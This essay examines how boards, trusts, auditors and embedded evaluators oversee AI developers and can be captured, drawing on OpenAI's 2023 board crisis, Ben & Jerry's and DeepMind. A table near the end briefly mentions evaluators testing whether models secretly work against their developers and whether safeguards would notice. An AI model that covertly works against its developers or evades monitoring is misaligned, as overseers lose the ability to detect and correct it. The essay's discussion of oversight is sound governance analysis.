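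A low score does not prove that a developer is careless, because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. One of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework on which they based the criteria, so developers with a different idea of good risk management could dispute the standard. The published quotations at least let a reader check each judgement.

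The scores are for 2025 policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed theirs, so the ranking may be out of date. The study also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Meta's revenue exceeds that amount in less than three minutes. A vague framework is also hard to violate, and a founder who controls the board can have an inconvenient one rewritten.

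### The argument for founder control

Meta's board defends the ten-vote shares by saying they let directors and managers focus on the long term. Applied to safety, the argument is that a founder can hold back a dangerous model for a year and keep their job even if the share price falls. A chief executive without such votes might give in to investors who wanted the model sold. Founder control also makes it clear to outsiders whom to blame for a bad release, while a committee of seven can spread the blame so widely that no member feels responsible.

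Investors have done reasonably well under founder control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, as Lichtenberg reports. But founders of promising companies may be better placed to insist on extra votes, in which case the votes did not cause the returns. Share prices also leave out most of the harm that a dangerous model might do to people other than investors.

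The argument also assumes that investors are the ones pushing for speed. In October 2025 Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value after investors became alarmed by its spending on AI, according to the shareholders who proposed equal votes. Those investors wanted restraint, and Zuckerberg, whose company lists "Move Fast" first among its core values, was free to ignore them.

Accountability usually means that somebody can remove the person responsible. Zuckerberg answers to courts and regulators, and lawsuits have some effect. In November 2025, he and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders over privacy failures. But courts normally act after the harm, and Meta's directors and other shareholders could not have voted him out beforehand.

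Anthropic's Founder LLC requires four people to agree, but a single controlling founder can override everyone else, which removes the benefit of having several people judge a release. The founder would have to be right about 87% of the time to match the seven independent directors in the earlier example, and someone who has spent years and billions of dollars on a model is poorly placed to judge it impartially.

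## Case histories: oversight bodies in conflict with the company

In 2023 OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, and its members chose their own successors. No founder or investor held a majority of votes over the board, and neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote a director out, so it had far more formal freedom than the boards of Meta or SpaceX. In November it dismissed the chief executive, but he returned to the job five days later.

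### What OpenAI's directors knew

The board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was the president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Three more directors had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

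Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to remove Altman. If all six directors had voted, with Altman and Brockman against, the result would have been four to two. Each of the four votes would have been decisive, since a three-three tie would have left Altman in place.

Toner described the board's reasons for firing Altman in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). The directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He also repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Toner conceded that Altman could explain away any single incident, so the case against him rested on the pattern they formed together.

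McCauley gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that the board's structure could resist investors only if management kept the directors informed, and that they had "real doubts" about what Altman told them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports another of the board's concerns, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board evaluated it.

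Evidence from inside the company turned these doubts into a plan. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). CTech reports that he set out his concerns in a 52-page document at the board's request. Toner recalled that in October 2023 two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman and did not think he would change, and sent screenshots as support.

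Toner also said that Altman lied to other directors that month to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed kinder to Anthropic than to OpenAI. If he had succeeded and an ally of his had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three on his dismissal. The attempt may have mattered as much as any of the earlier incidents, because it threatened the board's ability to act.

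The four directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. They expected Altman to do everything he could to stop the vote if he heard of it.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as a director and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Its public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

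When Altman was dismissed, many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares through a tender offer, in which outside investors buy stock from staff at a set price. After the dismissal, investors were pulling out of such deals and considering whether to value the shares at zero. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, the sale eventually closed in February 2024 at a price valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the old price were worth about $2.8 million at the new one.

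Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him, then hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive instead. On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, a paper on boards that can override investors. Sutskever also signed the letter.

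The remaining directors could still legally have held out. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could outvote Sutskever. But late on Tuesday they agreed to reinstate Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired a new three-person board that included Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

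The directors won some concessions in return. Altman accepted an outside investigation, and he and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Toner stresses that the final deal was neither of the only two options staff had heard of, which were the company's destruction or Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing.

Only the board could appoint directors, so the old board had to approve its own replacement. Altman probably did not influence the vote to dismiss him. The decision to bring him back was closer to a captured vote, although the directors themselves also wanted to keep the company from collapsing.

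### Why the decision did not last

Staff and Microsoft had enough leverage to defeat the OpenAI board's valid vote to remove Altman. The best evidence is that people who shared the directors' view of him still opposed his removal. Murati testified that he was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, yet she wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he signed the staff letter for much the same reason, Fortune (2026) reported.

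It is harder to tell how far money motivated the staff. Sutskever put his stake at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed. But he had also turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI. Toner mentions the share sale, but also employees' attachment to their teams and work, and their fear of Altman. She said some had seen him retaliate against critics and expected him to make their lives miserable if he returned.

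Toner argued in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025) that people who distrust a powerful colleague do better to keep quiet while that colleague seems likely to stay in power, so their criticism never accumulates. The Chinese directors who dissented only once their chair was leaving behaved the same way. If Toner is right, the 700 signatures overstate by an unknown amount how many employees wanted Altman back. Many of the employees surely did admire him.

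The vote was also badly prepared and poorly explained. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for a committee of the new board, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but they had rushed, given important stakeholders no notice, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

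Toner argues that any warning would have let Altman block the vote. That justifies secrecy beforehand, but not the lack of detail afterwards, when Murati was pressing the directors for fuller reasons. Toner told Clearer Thinking that the public had settled within hours on a story of safety versus progress, which she considers wrong. She called the board's reasons for not sharing more "long, complicated, and really not that interesting". A statement with two or three concrete examples might not have saved the decision, but it would have given doubtful employees something to weigh against their shares.

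The summary deserves some caution because Taylor and Summers, who ran the investigation, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI did not publish the full report.

A third possibility is that the directors were wrong about Altman. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. According to WilmerHale's summary, his conduct "did not mandate removal". However, a board may dismiss a chief executive without being required to.

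Some of the examples are also weaker than they sound. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the model behind ChatGPT had been publicly available since March 2022. When some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. Altman's silence about the launch would be clear misconduct only if he had broken a rule the board had set. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, but she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

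The four directors' votes were not statistically independent either. They had talked for weeks and relied heavily on the same insiders. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. If Murati's material was misleading, it could have misled all four. But the directors had seen some problems themselves, such as the undisclosed fund, and the former colleagues who testified in 2026 described similar behaviour.

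The jury in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without ruling on whether Altman had misled his board.

The evidence best supports a combination of the first two explanations. The directors were probably right that they could not rely on what Altman told them, but they badly misjudged how everyone else would react. Leverage made the reversal possible, and it happened quickly because the directors had prepared poorly.

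According to WilmerHale's summary, concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the chief executive's dismissal, although the case is often told as a dispute over a dangerous model and the paper on Ben & Jerry's still attributes the dismissal to safety concerns. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner called reports that a research breakthrough known as Q* had influenced the board "totally false". The vote therefore shows how staff reacted to losing a chief executive days before a share sale, which would threaten them far more than a two-month delay to a release.

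### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board, controlled by independent directors who choose their own successors. The contract gave this board primary responsibility for the subsidiary's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. This division works as long as a decision clearly falls within one side's responsibilities.

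Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the Israeli company that made and sold its ice cream, because it did not want its products sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever added that the brand would stay in Israel under a new arrangement. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, objected that the board had not approved that part.

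More than 30 US states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and several sold their Unilever holdings, including New York State, whose pension fund sold $111 million. The paper on Ben & Jerry's reports that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a very short period. The dispute probably caused only part of that loss, because Unilever also warned investors that week that rising costs would squeeze its profits.

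The Israeli licensee sued, and in 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel, which let him continue the sales the board had tried to end. Ben & Jerry's then sued its parent, arguing that the transfer broke the 2000 agreement. A federal judge refused to block the transfer because the harm to the brand was too speculative, and the two sides settled that December on confidential terms.

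Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping it from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. In March 2025 it added a claim that Unilever had decided to remove the brand's chief executive over his support for the social mission, without properly consulting the board. Unilever disputed the claims. That year it spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over the brand and the dispute. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the promised independence was gone.

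In December 2025 Magnum announced new governance rules for the board, including a nine-year limit on directors' service, which made Mittal ineligible because she had served longer. Such limits are common and are meant to keep directors from becoming too comfortable. But a parent company that can introduce one in the middle of a dispute can also choose when its leading opponent leaves, whatever the contract says about the board's powers.

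The paper on Ben & Jerry's argues that guardians who answer to nobody can both hurt investors and defeat their own mission, as the company's independent board did. It therefore prefers a "kill switch" like the one in Anthropic's trust arrangement, which lets a large majority of investors end the guardians' power. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have prospered under self-appointed controllers, but the paper doubts that this should reassure OpenAI's investors, because those controllers exist to make money for their beneficiaries and so rarely want to sacrifice profits.

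The same facts also support the opposite lesson. The board lost the dispute over Israel because Unilever owned the rights there and could transfer them. If any transfer of the brand had required the board's approval, its decision would have stood, at a higher cost to Unilever's investors. The 2000 agreement gave the directors enough power to start a public conflict but not to win it, which may be the worst arrangement for both sides.

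### Google's council and DeepMind's board

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in late March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had met. The eight members of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for James's removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One academic withdrew, and Google then said the council could not function as the company had wanted.

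The council would have had little power in any case. It could advise on products but not vote on them, and it planned only four meetings that year. Google had picked every member and could dissolve the council whenever it chose.

The petitioners raised a serious objection, that someone they saw as hostile to a group of people should not advise on technology that might harm that group. An argument on Google's side is that members who disagree with one another are less likely to share the same mistakes, so a council of only people acceptable to the staff would have been less independent of the staff. Google never found out whether the members could have worked together.

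DeepMind's attempt at oversight took longer and achieved even less. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 and, as part of the deal, agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published a list of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a nonprofit-style legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

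DeepMind's founders had most of their bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. By 2021 they were asking the owner that funded the laboratory to give up control. The owner had no need to agree, and the founders, unlike those of Ben & Jerry's, had no contract to sue under.

### The amoral-drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of companies to lose their social commitments over time "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers shareholders of a clean company a high price, planning to raise profits by polluting. Many shareholders may dislike pollution, but they sell because each has too few votes to have much effect on the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and start polluting before a bid is made. Dal Bó's bribed committee members give in for much the same reason as the shareholders.

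The usual defences take power from shareholders by writing commitments into the charter, letting founders keep extra votes or handing control to a foundation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders in roughly this way, but that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot easily replace.

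Suppose a company can launch a product that has a 40% chance of tripling the company's value and a 60% chance of ruining it. A supplier owed $2 million in cash would get $800,000 on average if the company launched, and so would want it to avoid the risk. An employee with $2 million in shares would end up with $2.4 million on average, and might favour the launch. Ordinary employees are cautious mainly because they could lose their jobs, but a good AI researcher can soon find another one. Suppliers with shares can have even more leverage than employees. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to Microsoft's servers.

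| Case | Who opposed the oversight body | Their main leverage | Fit with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Employees and Microsoft | Labour, computing power and money | Strong |
| Ben & Jerry's | Its parent company | Ownership of the business | Weak: pressure came from investors and state governments |
| Google's council | Google's employees | Public protest | Weak: staff objected on moral grounds |
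| DeepMind | Its parent company | Ownership and funding | Weak: the owner simply refused |

Only the OpenAI case fits the chapter's explanation well, and the chapter was written to explain that case. Its account of those events is also, by its own account, partly speculation. Owning shares doesn't by itself determine which side employees take. Google's employees also receive shares, yet thousands of them campaigned on an issue where they had nothing to gain financially. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2026 petition on pacing AI development may also have been acting against their financial interest.

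OpenAI's staff had more to lose than Google's. Within days, they could have lost nearly everything they had earned in equity, whereas Google's share price did not depend on an advisory council. It therefore seems more defensible to argue only that employees with shares will resist an oversight body when its decision threatens most of their wealth. That would make them a serious obstacle to dismissing a popular chief executive or halting development altogether, but a much smaller one to delaying a single model. Zico Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted the delays his committee asked for is consistent with this.

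The evidence of gradual drift at OpenAI is mixed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its preparations for advanced AI until 2024, testified that the company had moved from research towards products and closed two safety teams. She worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. But the board later added Kolter and Paul Christiano, who both know the subject well, and Kolter testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit ahead of safety. The chapter also raises the possibility that some founders were never firmly committed to the mission, which would mean OpenAI had less commitment to lose.

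An older explanation is enough to account for the conflicts at Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind. A company's owner can usually outlast an oversight body that depends on the company for its powers or money.

### Disputes that stay private

These four bodies all failed to get what they wanted, but they are weak evidence of how often oversight fails. A dispute becomes public mostly when somebody loses badly enough to resign, sue or talk to a reporter, and it goes unreported when a chief executive quietly accepts a board's objection.

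Public accounts can greatly understate how often oversight bodies win. Suppose these bodies win 70 of every 100 disputes, and the public hears about one in twenty of the wins and half of the losses. It would then hear about 3.5 wins and 15 losses, and conclude that they win about 19% of the time. These figures are invented, but the direction of the error is plausible. The Israeli boards whose minutes Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read had pushed out chief executives whose departures may have looked voluntary. Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is how the public learned that his committee had requested two formal delays.

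Quiet failures also stay hidden. Directors may drop an objection before anyone writes it down, or leave when their terms end without explaining why. During Ben & Jerry's two decades of private disagreements, the board may have reached many compromises that protected the mission, or it may have given way many times. If Altman had managed to remove Toner in October 2023, the public would probably have been told that she was leaving to spend more time on her research.

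## Proposed safeguards against capture and collusion

Altman would have found it harder to push Helen Toner off OpenAI's board in 2023 if its directors could lose their seats only for misconduct. But someone who wants to capture a vote can also choose the directors, pay them, decide what they read or change how their votes count, and most safeguards prevent only one of these.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the options for a board, made up of either employees or outsiders, that promotes ethical behaviour at an AI company. Employees learn more about the company, but management can disband their board at any time. Outsiders can sign a contract that makes their decisions binding, though a company that ignores a decision risks only a claim for breach of contract. In 2023 the only such board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews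 what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The paper recommends no single design. Developers have adopted several of the newer safeguards only since September 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

### Choosing voters and protecting their seats

The most direct protection is to let someone other than the controlling party choose the voters, as Anthropic's trust does for most of the company's board. Italian law similarly requires at least one director of a listed company to come from a list put forward by minority shareholders. Schuett and colleagues think the first appointments matter most and suggest having a special committee make them, with enough time to choose well. The people appointed should then pick their own successors, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction.

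A board that chooses its own members answers to nobody, which was the complaint about Ben & Jerry's board. A company can also follow the rules and still have a good deal of control over who is chosen, if it draws up the shortlist or the nominators quietly drop anyone management dislikes.

Choosing voters by lot makes it harder to influence who is chosen. Venice used alternating rounds of lots and elections to choose its doge for more than five centuries, and in 2014 the management scholars Hossam Zeitoun, Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey proposed adding a randomly selected chamber to company boards. If a developer draws three reviewers at random for each release from a pool of twelve, four of them captured, the captured reviewers will have a majority on 23.6% of panels. A chief executive who could pick the panel would give them a majority every time. Drawing the panel late also leaves little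 time to bribe its members. But few people can judge an AI model's risks, and a pool large enough to be safe might include people who can't. The controlling party would also try to influence who gets into the pool.

Independent agencies in American government, such as the Federal Reserve, offer a model for protecting overseers from removal. The president can influence these agencies but not simply command them. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed similar protection for the safety teams inside AI companies. His main example was OpenAI, where the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, members rotated every year, and nothing in the company's framework prevented their removal. The board therefore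 relied for information on people the chief executive controlled. Caputo proposed that the board ratify members' appointments and that members keep their posts when they disagree with management.

He accepts that this would slow decisions and use money that could go to beneficial products. The protection also depends on its wording and on who enforces it. A company that can't dismiss a safety team can dissolve it, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness team in 2026, or cut its staff and give its work to somebody else. Statutory protection didn't stop President Trump from dismissing two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect while it considered the case.

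Removal protection also protects directors who are already captured. If a founder has filled three of seven seats with allies and then agrees that directors can be removed only for cause, the allies become harder to remove. A developer should therefore change who appoints directors before it protects them from removal. Even then, if one seat comes up each year, a new nominator could take seven years to replace all three allies.

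Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision the member made on the merits. This rule covers proven misconduct but not a director who has become too friendly with the chief executive. A single fixed term would help, because that director would eventually have to leave and could not be reappointed.

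### Removing the financial reward

A voter who owns shares in the developer loses money when a release is delayed. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) applies the same rule to outsiders who assess its models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

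A ban on owning shares excludes many of the most knowledgeable people, since experienced AI researchers often own shares in a developer they once worked for. They could sell or give the shares away, but some would rather turn down the seat. The ban also leaves the controlling party free to offer other rewards, such as a later job or a contract for the voter's firm. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its rules for outside assessors. A cooling-off period makes a promised reward less attractive and less believable by delaying it.

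Someone has to pay the voters even if they hold no shares. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a separate trust. The board had an annual budget of $20 million, and its members reportedly earned six-figure salaries. Advance funding means Meta cannot cut the budget right after an unwelcome ruling, but the trust will eventually need more money. Caputo suggests a similar fund for safety teams, one that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

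Generous pay makes voters harder to bribe, but it also gives them more to lose if they are not reappointed. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice. At a hypothetical salary of $300,000 a year, up to $1.8 million of a member's future pay would depend on reappointment. Whoever decides on renewals therefore has more influence over a well-paid member than over a volunteer. Offering the same salary for a single longer term would avoid this problem.

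Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, falls short of the open letter's standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has some reason to be honest because it has a reputation to protect with many other clients, but it could lose both the evaluation contract and the joint business if it is too critical.

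### Giving voters their own sources

Management's report may be wrong or incomplete even if nobody intends to mislead the board. Schuett and colleagues list several ways a company can distort what its overseers learn, including withholding information, sending it late and burying it in long documents. Whistleblowers may exaggerate problems. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective sources, and advise boards to compare information from several sources.

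Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. If they report to the board, and the board decides their pay and dismissal, the chief executive has less chance to soften their findings. Large banks commonly work this way, but most of the AI safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing on internal audit. An auditor who knows accounting but not machine learning may confirm only that staff filled in the right forms. Auditors could also be lenient with a department they inspect if they hope to be promoted into it.

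A board can also employ its own staff. A few researchers working for the safety committee could rerun a disputed test before a vote, which would at least reveal errors in the company's analysis. They would cost little compared with training a model, but they would need access to confidential systems, which management could delay. The committee would also have to hire carefully, because staff on loan from the company would return to their old managers afterwards.

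Employees can warn the board if they have a safe way to reach it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, but warn that a badly run channel could make things worse. California's 2025 law on AI safety frameworks requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for staff who assess catastrophic risks, and to share its reports with directors at least quarterly, though a report about a director does not have to go to that director. Anonymity gives staff little protection when only a few people saw the test result they are reporting.

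The three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 illustrate another difficulty, which is that staff may be too afraid of dismissal to contact a safety committee. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the employees had broken rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. A developer could reduce the fear of dismissal by letting the safety committee review the case of anyone fired soon after contacting it. Some employees would then contact the committee mainly to protect their jobs, but that seems tolerable.

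### The White House accord and audit duties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of directors oversee the results and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

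The fourth layer matters most for votes because the committee would hear from the auditor as well as management. But at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove everyone who might sit on that committee.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord adds no legal duty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow audit scope and then issue a favourable report on its own work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but her example is realistic.

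The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which lets the companies under audit influence what the audits examine. The meetings may also bring legal trouble. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development. Agreeing on how to audit a model is easier to defend than agreeing to release models more slowly, but it still requires competitors to talk to each other.

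Since 2002, US law has required a listed company's audit committee, not its managers, to hire, pay and oversee the outside financial auditor. A developer's safety committee could do the same with its AI auditor, so that a chief executive who disliked a finding could not replace the auditor the next year. This wouldn't help much if the chief executive had captured the committee.

Some states have gone further than the accord. Illinois law requires safety audits, and in autumn 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Unlike a voluntary promise, a legal duty remains binding when a developer finds it inconvenient. But an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies, so an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework may approve a company whose framework is weak.

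The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 by sponsors including Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is meant to address this. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that criticises parts of the bill, large developers would undergo annual audits of their compliance with their published frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework would be adequate if followed. A safety committee that received this judgement would know much more than one told only that staff had followed the framework. The bill would also override some state law, so it could affect audit duties like the one in Illinois.

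### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The evaluators have no vote on releases, but they can help the voters by learning things management has not chosen to report, which makes the voters less likely to all make the same mistake.

At Anthropic, six people from the evaluation nonprofit METR have company computers, office space and about the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without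 revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the organisations' tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits of the agreements. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the magazine's criticism with some care.

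| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
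| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter a worried employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

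Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This protection is useful because readers of its reports, including OpenAI's directors, can at least find out what Apollo couldn't check.

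Evaluators can be captured too. Anthropic and OpenAI choose them, and a group that lost its access would lose much of its purpose. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relied on strong relationships with the companies, which affected the design of an earlier pilot and how readily it objected to redactions. Companies can therefore influence an evaluator without threatening it. One remedy is to let the safety committee or a public body choose the evaluators. Another, which the open letter recommends, is to use several organisations and encourage them to disclose where they disagree. A developer would then have to influence all of them to hide a bad finding that they had all seen.

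Six evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners, whereas six evaluators would struggle just to read what an AI company produces. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They reported that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers.

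Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluation may still amount to little if the findings carry no weight in decisions. A rule could give them weight by barring the safety committee from voting on a release until it had read the evaluators' report and questioned them without management in the room. The developer would lose some time, and slow evaluators could delay a release, so the rule would need a deadline.

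### Recusal, delay and the agenda

Recusal protects the vote itself by keeping directors with a conflict of interest out of the decision, and Schuett and colleagues treat abstention in such cases as compulsory. But if a majority of the board decides who has a conflict, it can overlook its friends' ties and exclude a troublesome colleague over a minor one. A recused director can also share their views with colleagues privately before the vote.

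Recusal can also change the result by accident. Suppose the five directors on OpenAI's nine-member company board who work there or have business ties all recused themselves from a vote. If they left the room, the other four would fall short of the default quorum of five. If they stayed and abstained, they would count as present, and four yes votes would not be a majority of nine, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting no. Bylaws can avoid this by counting only the unconflicted directors, but then three of the remaining four might decide for the whole board.

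A minority veto protects a few doubters from being outvoted. A milder version lets them postpone a decision but not block it, as the British House of Lords can with most legislation. Take the earlier board of seven, with three directors captured in favour of release and the other four each right 70% of the time. If any two directors can demand a month's delay, they delay 91.6% of bad releases and 34.8% of good ones. A rule requiring six votes for release would block the same percentages, but a month's delay does far less harm than a rejection. The delay achieves little unless somebody uses the month to investigate. Allowing only one delay per model would stop captured directors from obstructing a release forever.

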